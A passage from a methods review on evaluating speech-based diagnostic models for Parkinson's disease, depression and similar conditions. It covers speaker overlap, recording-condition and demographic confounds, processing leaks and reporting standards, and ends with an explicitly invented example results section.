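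The other datasets do not clearly support Jouaiti and Ma's conclusion that silence often does as well as full audio. In MDVR-KCL, silence did much worse than full audio with every feature set. Noise reduction raised one of the silence scores from 0.52 to 0.87, which shows how unstable a score from seven speakers can be. In DAIC-WOZ, silence matched full audio with two feature sets and did worse with the third. But always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66, so neither kind of audio was very useful.

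The NeuroVoz result is harder to explain. Its creators report recording everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment, yet models scored nearly as well on silence as on speech. Speech left in the silent segments, breathing, or undocumented differences between sessions could all be responsible.

The best prevention is to record patients and controls in the same room, with the same equipment and over the same months. Cleaning the audio afterwards is less reliable. When Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the TORGO recordings, a classifier using silence still scored 0.92. If the controls have to come from elsewhere, comparisons among patients may be safer. *Comparator Loss* (2025) uses recordings from a service that builds synthetic voices for people who expect to lose their own. According to the paper, the healthy controls were recorded differently, but this should leave comparisons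 between groups of the service's users largely unaffected.

Researchers can also check whether a model can identify the recording site among patients only. If it can, this cannot be because one site had more patients than the other. Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran a similar check on blood samples from people with Parkinson's disease recruited in two waves. A model identified a patient's wave with an AUROC of 0.906. Within the one wave that had equal numbers of patients and controls (18 of each), a model could still detect the disease, with an AUROC of 0.838.

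### Age and sex

Parkinson's disease is about 1.5 times as common in men as in women. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga et al., 2026) reports that healthy men's voices average about 120 Hz and healthy women's about 220 Hz, so pitch alone reveals a lot about a speaker's sex.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of patients and controls, but 80% of the patients and 40% of the controls are men. A model that labels every man "Parkinson's" and every woman "healthy" is right for 80% of patients and 60% of controls. It reaches 70% accuracy on new speakers without detecting any sign of disease. Little and Varoquaux agreed that age can cause the same problem.

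Brenner, van Alen and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, measured how splitting and balancing the data affected accuracy on recordings of a held "aaah" from the mPower smartphone study. Keeping each speaker's recordings in the same set lowered a support vector machine's accuracy from 83.2% to 71.3%. With a random half of the data, accuracy was 70.2%, but with a half chosen to balance the diagnoses and sexes and match the age distributions, it was 61.4%. With only a fifth of the data, accuracy was 67.8% for the random subset and 56.2% for the balanced one.

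The smaller amount of data therefore explains little of the drop, but age and sex may not explain all the rest. Balancing the diagnoses also lowers to 50% the score a model could get by always giving the more common answer, while a random half keeps the original imbalance. A fairer comparison would balance the diagnoses in both halves.

A model can work better for some speakers than for others even when the groups are balanced. Akhaddar and colleagues balanced several Parkinson's datasets by sex, diagnosis and, where possible, age. Models trained on one sex still failed on the other. Researchers should therefore balance sex within each diagnosis and report scores for men and women separately.

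Matching can mean discarding many speakers, and a small dataset rarely has enough to spare. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* keeps every speaker and adjusts the measurements instead. In its subset of NeuroVoz, the patients average 71.5 years old and the controls 64.0. The paper groups speakers by sex and broad age range, then scales each measure using the median and spread of the training speakers in the same group. This removes the usual pitch difference between men and women. But if nearly everyone in a group is a patient, the group's median reflects the disease, so the scaling can remove signs of the disease too.

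### Leaks in processing

A processing leak occurs when a step outside the model uses information from the test speakers. Sharma's *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured the effects of such leaks in eight datasets, and Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) did so in 2,047. Both ran the same analysis with and without each mistake. They used tabular data, so their effect sizes are only a rough guide for speech. The table also includes Datta and Miranda Soberanis' result from blood samples.

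| Mistake | Rise in AUROC | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with all the data | About 0 | Sharma |
| Scaling with all the data | 0.005 | Roth, datasets cut to 50 rows |
| Stopping training at the best test score | 0.008 | Roth, full datasets |
| Copying a fifth of the test items into training | 0.015 | Sharma |
| Selecting features with all the labels | 0.019 | Sharma |
| Selecting features with all the labels | 0.287 | Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 59 people |
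| Picking the best of several models on the test data | 0.115 | Roth, datasets cut to 50 rows |
| Picking the best of ten random seeds on the test data | 0.137 | Roth, datasets cut to 50 rows |

**Selecting features** on the full dataset before cross-validation can inflate the score. If a researcher has 6,373 acoustic measures from 40 speakers, about 64 will differ between patients and controls at the 1% significance level by chance, even if none are related to the illness. If the researcher keeps those measures and then runs cross-validation, they will already fit the test speakers, because those speakers' labels helped to choose them.

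Selecting features using the test speakers' labels can inflate a score even when every test speaker is new. Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured this effect in a dataset with 22,277 measures of gene activity and one blood sample per person, so no one could be in both the training and test sets. When they used everyone's labels to choose the 50 measures that best separated patients from controls, the AUROC was 0.998. When they repeated the choice within each training fold, it was 0.711. Choosing the measures that varied most, without using the labels, caused no inflation. The remedy is to split the speakers first, then select features again in every fold using only the training speakers.

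Researchers usually put measures on a common scale by subtracting each measure's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these values from the whole dataset, the test recordings slightly affect the training data. This does little harm because it uses no labels, and researchers can easily avoid it by calculating the values from the training speakers alone and applying them to the test speakers. *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features* scales the UCI Parkinson's voice data this way, after assigning 22 people to training and 9 to testing.

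**Augmenting the data.** Researchers often add artificial examples when one diagnosis is rare. A common method, SMOTE, takes a recording xᵢ from the rare class and a similar one xⱼ, and creates a new point between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where λ is a random number from 0 to 1

If researchers use SMOTE to create artificial examples of the rare class before the split, a training example can be partly made from a test speaker's recording. Grouping by speaker cannot reliably fix this afterwards, because an example made from two people's recordings does not belong to either speaker. Altered copies of recordings cause a similar problem if they lose their speaker code. Researchers should create artificial examples only from training speakers, after the split. They can also give the rare class more weight. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compares SMOTE with weighting on customer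 data and finds that, under the same faulty procedure, only SMOTE inflated the score.

Scores can be heavily inflated in small datasets when copies of a rare case end up in both the training and test data, but the best estimate of this effect is uncertain. Roth reports that copying rare cases raised AUROC by 0.247 in datasets of 50 rows. The paper is inconsistent about whether the copies were split between training and test data, so the figure may not measure this leak.

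Choosing the threshold on the test speakers makes accuracy look too high. Suppose a useless model ranks five patients and five controls at random. If the researcher tries every threshold and reports the highest accuracy, the reported accuracy will average 65%. With 20 patients and 20 controls, it will still average 59%. AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the chosen threshold.

Stopping training when the test score peaks is a similar mistake. Its average effect in Roth's data was small, but Del Pup and colleagues found a clear effect with neural networks tested on one person at a time. Both choices should be made on a separate group of speakers, as in nested cross-validation. Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, had 1,105 people, enough to set some aside just for choosing the threshold. With 30 speakers, it may be better to fix the threshold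 in advance.

Splitting by speaker code keeps test speakers out of the training data only if each person has one code. Someone might join a study twice, get a new code after reinstalling an app, or appear in two datasets that a researcher combines. In the stuttering podcasts, hosts sometimes appear as guests on other shows.

One person in the UCI Parkinson's voice data may have two subject codes, which could explain why some sources count 31 people and others 32. *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* describes 23 patients, 8 controls and one subject with recordings "under both conditions". If that subject is one of the 31 people under a second code, folds grouped by code could put the same person in both training and test sets. The effect on the score is unknown, and the overlap could even lower it if the two codes have conflicting labels.

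Researchers can look for duplicates by comparing ages, dates and other records, then running a speaker recogniser on every pair of codes. Sixty codes make 1,770 pairs, so a recogniser that wrongly matches 1% of pairs from different speakers would produce about 18 false matches, few enough to check by hand.

### Testing on another corpus or clinic

A new corpus or clinic has its own rooms, microphones and way of recruiting people, so a model tested there can no longer rely on shortcuts specific to the original dataset. But it can still use shortcuts that both datasets share. If patients are older than controls in both, a model that detects age will work on both.

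Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, changed the test conditions in stages. They trained simple classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease in Spanish, German and Czech speech, using either 88 acoustic measures or embeddings from nine networks. They used a speaker-independent test within one corpus as the reference and scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of patients and controls classified correctly.

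| Test data | Average change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same test speakers repeating the task in the same session | −1.9 points |
| Other Spanish speakers, recorded in noisier or cleaner conditions | −12.5 points |
| Another corpus in another language | −16.3 points |

Recording conditions appear to matter a great deal. In the second test, which kept the language and tasks the same, models trained on clean recordings lost 16 to 19 points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost only 7 to 8 points on clean ones.

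The drop in the third test is harder to interpret because the language, the equipment and the patients all differed. The German patients had been diagnosed about seven months earlier on average, and the Spanish patients more than ten years earlier. A model that had learned real signs of advanced Parkinson's disease could still miss early cases.

Kopar and colleagues also tested whether the models could distinguish Parkinson's disease from dementia. Of 540 combinations of features, training data and tasks, only nine separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people even moderately well in a new German group. Those nine gave people with dementia similarly high scores for Parkinson's. The group included only 18 people with Parkinson's, so this is weak evidence about the models in general. But researchers cannot test for this confusion with a dataset containing only Parkinson's patients and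 healthy controls, however they split it.

*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* reports an AUROC of 0.63 for detecting depression across two psychiatric clinics, compared with 0.93 in the same research group's earlier single-site study. The model detected 95% of people with depression but correctly ruled it out in only 32% of those without it. Removing the effects of age and education lowered the AUROC to 0.59. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to the age, education and severity of depression in its training group. The new group had only 39 people, so some of the drop could also be due to chance.

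*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review that covers brain scans and movement sensors as well as speech, found that more than nine in ten studies had no external validation. Of the ten studies whose internal and external results could be compared, eight reported lower performance on the external data and two reported higher.

A model's score can drop at a new site even if the model did not rely on a shortcut at the first. *Listening to the Mind* notes that shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio change with the microphone and room, so a real sign of illness can be measured differently at another clinic. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If AUROC stays high but accuracy falls, the threshold may be wrong for the new site. If a model trained and tested on different speakers within the new corpus also does badly, the new recordings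 or patients may be harder to classify. If the original model can predict the diagnosis from silence at the first site but not at the second, recording conditions become a much more likely explanation.

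## How have published studies split their data, and what should a report state?

Several reviews have checked how studies split their data in part of clinical speech research or in a neighbouring field, but none has covered clinical speech research as a whole. They suggest that speaker overlap was common and that many papers describe the split too briefly for a reader to rule out overlap.

### How common is speaker overlap?

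The clearest count covers wearable sensors and smartphones rather than speech. Saeb and colleagues searched for studies from 2010 onwards that used cross-validation to predict a clinical outcome from such devices. Of the 62 eligible studies, 28 (45%) split records at random and 34 kept each person's records together. Saeb and colleagues excluded papers whose split they could not determine, so the 45% applies only to papers with reasonably clear methods.

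Any reader can use one of their rules for sorting the papers. If a study has more folds than people, some people's records must be in more than one fold, whatever the paper calls its method.

Forty-seven of the papers reported an accuracy that Saeb and colleagues could compare. The median error was 5.6% with random splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. The studies addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference, but controlled comparisons on speech data also mostly find lower error with random splits. Other researchers did not seem to discount the random-split papers, which had a median of 9.0 citations, compared with 10.5 for the others.

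*Voice disorders classification using machine learning* (Gupta, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 80 papers it reviewed did not clearly describe how they separated training from test data. The papers covered models that choose between three or more classes, such as vocal fold paralysis, laryngitis and a healthy voice. Of these papers, 52 used cross-validation, 25 used a single test set, and three did not explain how they split the data at all. The review cites only three papers that explicitly kept speakers in the training data out of the test data.

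Some of the other 77 may have kept speakers apart without reporting it, and a random split creates no speaker overlap if each person made only one recording. But readers cannot tell which of the reported accuracies (39% to 99%) describe performance on new patients.

*Clinical Decision Support Using Speech Signal Analysis* gives a more favourable picture. It describes speaker-independent cross-validation as the way its 72 studies of neurological disorders guarded against overfitting, but does not count how many used it. It also covers only studies that collected their own recordings, and researchers who have met their participants may be more likely to split the data by participant than those who download a 195-row table.

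### Twenty-five studies of depression

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues checked the methods and, where possible, the code of 25 studies from an earlier systematic review of depression detection. They conclude that 12 of the 25 (48%) had data leakage or were at high risk of it, mostly because the same speakers were in both the training and test data.

Sha and colleagues report a specific overlap between the sets for eight of the 12 studies. They suspected two more because the training and validation errors followed each other too closely, and another because its researchers had cut the audio into 15-second segments and "likely" spread them across sets. The only reason they give for the last is that the whole paper is about identifying speakers. A cautious reading is that about a third of all the studies had a documented overlap and a few more may have had one.

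If overlap were the main reason for high scores in this group, the 12 flagged studies should do better than the rest. On the figures that Sha and colleagues tabulate, they do not: the median accuracy is 82% for the flagged studies and 83% for the other 13. The highest scores do fit the suspicion. Sha and colleagues also compute Youden's J, which is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of ill people the model detects and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect model gives 1. Five studies have a J of at least 0.80, and four of those are among the flagged ones. With so few studies, and with 20 of the 25 using DAIC-WOZ, neither pattern is strong evidence.

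Sha and colleagues also ran an experiment on Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from five specialty clinics in North America. About 13% of the participants who filled in a depression questionnaire scored above the usual cut-off. The researchers split each person's reading of a standard passage in half and averaged 60 acoustic measures over each half. They trained a nearest-neighbour model on first halves and tested it on second halves. The model gave each second half the majority label of the five most similar first halves in the training data. In one condition the training data contained no test speakers, and in the other it could include their first halves. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

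| Test speakers | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Could also be in training | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The experiment shows that overlap alone can more than double J, even for a crude model. Using five neighbours probably limited the effect, because a speaker's own first half had only one of the five votes. The experiment does not quite support the abstract's claim that strong results can appear without any real signal. The labels were people's real questionnaire results, not shuffled ones, so some signal of depression could have been present in both conditions. The permutation test of Chaibub Neto and colleagues is the better design for this question. The result with overlap was also not strong, since always answering "not depressed" would be right for about 87% of these people.

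Accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 across the 50 runs. A nearest-neighbour model has no random starting weights, so this spread must come from which people were drawn for training and testing. Only one of the 25 published studies repeated its analysis with several random seeds.

Sha and colleagues then tried four kinds of model on the same collection, with no speaker in both the training and test data, and found no reliable sign of depression, anxiety or loneliness. For depression, the average J was between 0 and 0.08. These results are a reason for caution about simple models, but they are weaker evidence about what is possible, because Sha and colleagues did not tune any of their models and could not fine-tune a speech network without the raw audio.

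### From 91% to 100% on one small dataset

Reported accuracy can rise when many groups work on the same few speakers, as it did with the UCI Parkinson's voice data. *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* (Vaiciukynas, Verikas and colleagues, 2017) lists accuracies that others had published on the dataset's 32 people. The first paper on the data reported 91.4%. Later ones reported 91.8% and 99.49%, and three reported 100%.

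Vaiciukynas and colleagues suspected that these high scores came from having the same people in the training and test data, since the papers did not state that they had kept them apart. They could not prove it for any one paper. They cite a comparison on the same data in which accuracy was 92.75% when the researchers held out one recording at a time and 81.53% when they held out one person at a time. Always answering "Parkinson's" gives about 75%, so the model's advantage over that baseline shrank by nearly two thirds. A score above 90% on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a model works on new patients unless the paper explains the split.

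Vaiciukynas and colleagues also point to a possible cause. Two studies on other Parkinson's datasets had followed published guidelines that do not stress keeping training and test subjects separate. Some of the same researchers later published a paper that no longer cited those guidelines and stated that no subject was ever in both the training and test groups.

### Why accuracy falls as datasets grow

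The analysis of 59 classifiers that Ng and colleagues use to show over-optimism in the field first appeared in a paper by Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, from 2022. They took the studies from three earlier meta-analyses. Each classifier separated healthy people either from people with Alzheimer's disease or from people with another cognitive impairment, such as mild cognitive impairment. They then fitted a regression:

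accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 × (1 for other impairments, 0 for Alzheimer's disease)

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software, the formula predicts an accuracy of 88% for an Alzheimer's study with a sample of 30 and 79% for one with a sample of 300.

Berisha and colleagues propose two reasons why accuracy falls when more data should raise it:

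- **Overfitting.** Researchers may choose features or settings using the same data they later test on. They may also build on what earlier groups found to work on that dataset. Both raise the score, and both do so most when the dataset is small.
- **Publication bias.** Scores from small test sets scatter widely around the true value. If ten groups study small datasets and only the luckiest few publish, readers see the top of the scatter. With larger datasets the scatter is narrower, so the luckiest result is closer to the truth.

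Their data collection could add to the second effect, because they took only the best model when a paper reported several. The best of several noisy scores overestimates true performance by more when the noise is larger.

Random splits would produce the same downward slope. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, speaker overlap inflated scores most when there were few people. But the regression includes only sample size and type of diagnosis, not how each study split its data, so it cannot show how much of the slope is due to overlap. Some of the slope could also be harmless, because larger studies may include milder or more varied patients, who are harder to classify. Estimating the effect of overlap would require recording the splitting unit for each of the 59 classifiers and adding it to the regression.

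Ng and colleagues, who include Berisha, later gave data leakage more weight, but they added no information about splits, so this is a change of judgement rather than a new result. Their definition of leakage includes reusing one test set over the years, which can happen even if every study puts different speakers in its training and test sets.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is the main reporting guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 27-item checklist, which replaces a 2015 version and applies to both simple regression and machine learning.

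The most important rule for splitting, given in the glossary by Collins and colleagues, is that the data used to evaluate a model should have "no overlap in participants" with the training data and be separate from any data used to tune settings or choose between models. In a speech dataset, avoiding participant overlap rules out a random split of recordings whenever speakers have more than one. Collins and colleagues add that the evaluation data should represent the people for whom the model is meant.

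The definition, taken literally, also rules out some legitimate tests. When a tool is meant to follow known patients, its training and test participants overlap by design. Researchers who build such a tool should say that they depart from the definition and explain why the intended use requires it.

In machine learning, "validation data" often means the data used for tuning, while in medicine it usually means the data used to measure performance. A sentence such as "we validated the model on separate speakers" could therefore mean either. TRIPOD+AI uses "evaluation" for measuring performance, and speech papers would be easier to read if they did the same.

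PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the quality of a prediction study and its risk of bias, so it is mainly for reviewers and readers. Its development began alongside TRIPOD+AI, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*. STARD-AI covers studies that measure the diagnostic accuracy of an AI-based test, and was still in preparation when TRIPOD+AI appeared. A paper that develops a new speech classifier falls under TRIPOD+AI, while one that compares a finished classifier with neurologists' diagnoses in a clinic is closer to the scope of STARD-AI.

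A guideline written for all of medicine cannot cover every problem with speech data. For example, a rule of "no overlap in participants" does not specify that researchers should check whether one person has two speaker codes, or that they should keep speakers separate in both the inner and outer folds of nested cross-validation.

### A benchmark with fixed folds

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on the folds in advance. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) fixes the folds for two Spanish-language collections that other researchers can obtain, PC-GITA (100 speakers) and NeuroVoz (108 speakers). About half of the speakers in each have Parkinson's disease. The benchmark defines early-stage disease as a diagnosis no more than five years old and a severity of stage 2 or below on the five-stage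 Hoehn and Yahr scale.

The benchmark has five fixed folds, with no speaker shared between the training, validation and test sets of a fold. Each validation and test set has six early-stage patients and six healthy speakers, balanced by sex within each collection and diagnosis. Over the five folds, 30 early-stage patients are tested. All the remaining speakers, including patients at later stages, are available for training.

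The procedure for each fold is also fixed:

1. Train for at most 20 passes through the data, and stop early if there is no improvement for five.
2. Keep the version of the model with the highest AUROC on the validation speakers.
3. Choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the same validation speakers.
4. Apply that model and threshold, unchanged, to the test speakers.
5. Repeat with five random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

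Zhong and colleagues first scored single recordings, then averaged each model's outputs over several recordings of each speaker. Averaging over ten sentences per speaker raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 across their three models. Averaging over three vowels made little difference and made one model slightly worse.

They also report each collection separately. On a task in which people repeat "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they can, the same method was the best of the three in both collections, but its AUROC was 0.91 in PC-GITA and 0.75 in NeuroVoz. A single average would have hidden this difference, which could be due to the accent, the recording conditions or the patients.

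Fixed folds make it fair to compare two methods, because both are trained and tested on the same people, but they are less useful for estimating how uncertain a result is. The standard deviations in the benchmark, often only 0.01 to 0.05, come from retraining on the same speakers with new random seeds, so they don't measure how the result would change with 30 other patients. If a model detected 24 of 30 patients, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be about 63% to 90%.

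A popular benchmark is also prone to the slow overfitting that Ng and colleagues describe. As a partial safeguard, Gupta and colleagues suggest testing the finished model once, at the end of the study, on data from a second clinic or database whenever one is available.

### What a report should state

The list below is for studies that test a diagnostic model on a small speech dataset. Most items take a sentence or two to report.

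1. **The intended use.** Saeb and colleagues make this the starting point, because the right split depends on it. Gupta and colleagues would add the decision that the model is meant to support. A model that tells vocal nodules from polyps could help a throat specialist, but a family doctor mainly needs to know whom to refer.

2. **The number of speakers and recordings in each class.** The report should give totals, the range per speaker and the numbers in each fold. Without the number of speakers, readers cannot work out an interval or check whether there were more folds than people. Age and sex belong here too, though 45 of the 80 papers on voice disorders gave no demographic information.

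3. **The splitting unit, at every stage.** "Five-fold cross-validation" is not enough. "We kept all of a speaker's recordings in the same fold" is, provided that it is also true of the data used for tuning. Some models have a hidden split of their own. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of rows and can estimate its accuracy from the rows that the tree did not see. Vaiciukynas and colleagues had to change the software so that a speaker's recordings were all in or all out. Gupta and colleagues warn of another easy mistake with neural networks: if the network is not reset between folds, it has already trained on the next fold's test speakers.

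4. **The fold assignments and the code.** A list of speaker codes with a fold number beside each lets others check for overlap and repeat the comparison. Sha and colleagues found speaker overlap in one of the depression studies by reading its published code.

5. **Results for speakers, with intervals.** A diagnosis belongs to a person, so the main score should count people, with an interval based on speakers rather than recordings.

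6. **The score of a constant answer.** One of Sha and colleagues' random forests detected depression with an accuracy of 78%, which sounds respectable. Always answering "not depressed" would have scored about 87%, and the model's J was 0.01. Gupta and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for a similar reason. With two classes it is simply (J + 1)/2, so a constant answer always gets 50%.

7. **How the researchers chose features, settings and the threshold.** Saeb and colleagues advise tuning only inside the training data. The paper should say how many options the researchers compared, and confirm that the test speakers had no part in the choice or in making any artificial recordings.

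8. **Every division of the speakers that was tried.** A paper should give the number of divisions and seeds and the range of scores, with the main one fixed in advance. Otherwise a reader cannot tell a typical result from the luckiest of ten, which is the kind of selection that Berisha and colleagues suspect across the whole literature.

Checks for recording artefacts, such as testing the model on silence, belong in the same report but do not depend on the split.

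If space is short, the most important items to report are the splitting unit and the number of speakers classified correctly, because readers can work out much of the rest from them.

### Should a paper report the random-split score at all?

Researchers disagree about whether to report the score from a random split. Saeb and colleagues argue that random splits have no place in diagnostic studies, and if they are right, there would be no reason to report that score. Sha and colleagues also recommend putting different participants in the training and test sets.

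Others find the random-split score useful alongside the speaker-independent score, in line with Max Little's suggestion to run both. In *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021) predicted survival in 24 minipigs, each with blood samples from three days after exposure to radiation. They split the data both at random and by animal, and the random split always gave equal or higher accuracy.

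Reporting accuracy under two splitting schemes can mislead readers. Chopra and colleagues call the subject-wise accuracy "downwardly biased" and attribute the gap between the two scores to overfitting in one scheme and underfitting in the other, which encourages readers to assume that the true accuracy lies somewhere in between. But even the subject-wise accuracy may have been too high. Its peak of about 95% came from trying gene sets of many sizes and picking the size that scored best on the same animals used to measure accuracy, only seven of which had died.

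Reviewers who collect results from many papers often take the highest from each. Berisha and colleagues took each paper's best model, and Saeb and colleagues took the highest accuracy when a paper compared several classifiers or feature sets. A random-split score of 98% in a results table could easily end up in a meta-analysis as the method's accuracy, regardless of any caveats in the text.

A paper can still report a random-split score as a diagnostic, using the same data, model and scoring as the main result. A gap between the two scores can be a sign that the model may be recognising speakers, and the random-split score helps readers compare the new result with older papers that used random splits. The score should have its own label in the table, with a sentence saying that it does not estimate performance on new patients. It should not appear in the abstract or be used to choose between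 models. A paper that does not discuss speaker recognition or compare its results with older work can leave it out.

### A model report

The paragraph and table below show how a short results section could cover the list. The study and all its numbers are invented.

> We designed this model to help neurologists decide which newly referred patients to examine first, so we tested it only on speakers who were not in its training data. The dataset has 48 speakers: 28 with Parkinson's disease (286 recordings, 6 to 14 each) and 20 without (198 recordings, 7 to 13 each). We divided the speakers into four folds of seven patients and five controls, and kept all of a speaker's recordings in one fold. For each test fold, we used only the other 36 speakers to scale the measures, choose one of six penalty strengths and set the threshold. We made these choices with three inner folds, also divided by speaker,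 and trained a new model each time. We then averaged the model's outputs over each speaker's recordings. The model classified 35 of 48 speakers correctly (73%, 95% interval 59% to 83%). Classifying every speaker as having Parkinson's would be correct for 28 (58%). The interval does not include the effect of training on a different group of people. We fixed this division of the speakers before training and later repeated the whole analysis with nine other divisions. We provide the code and a list of the speakers in each fold. We also ran the model with a random split of recordings as a diagnostic, but that score does not estimate performance on new patients.

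| Invented result | Unit scored | Score | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main result: new speakers** | | | |
| AUROC | Speaker | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Patients detected | Speaker | 21 of 28 (75%) | 57% to 87% |
| Controls correctly cleared | Speaker | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |
| Accuracy | Speaker | 35 of 48 (73%) | 59% to 83% |
| **For comparison** | | | |
| Accuracy of always answering "Parkinson's" | Speaker | 28 of 48 (58%) | None |
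| AUROC over all ten divisions of the speakers | Speaker | Median 0.77 | Range 0.71 to 0.82 |
| AUROC from silence only, new speakers | Speaker | 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.71 |
| **Diagnostic only: effect of speaker overlap** | | | |
| AUROC, new speakers | Recording | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| AUROC, random split | Recording | 0.93 | Not an estimate for new patients |
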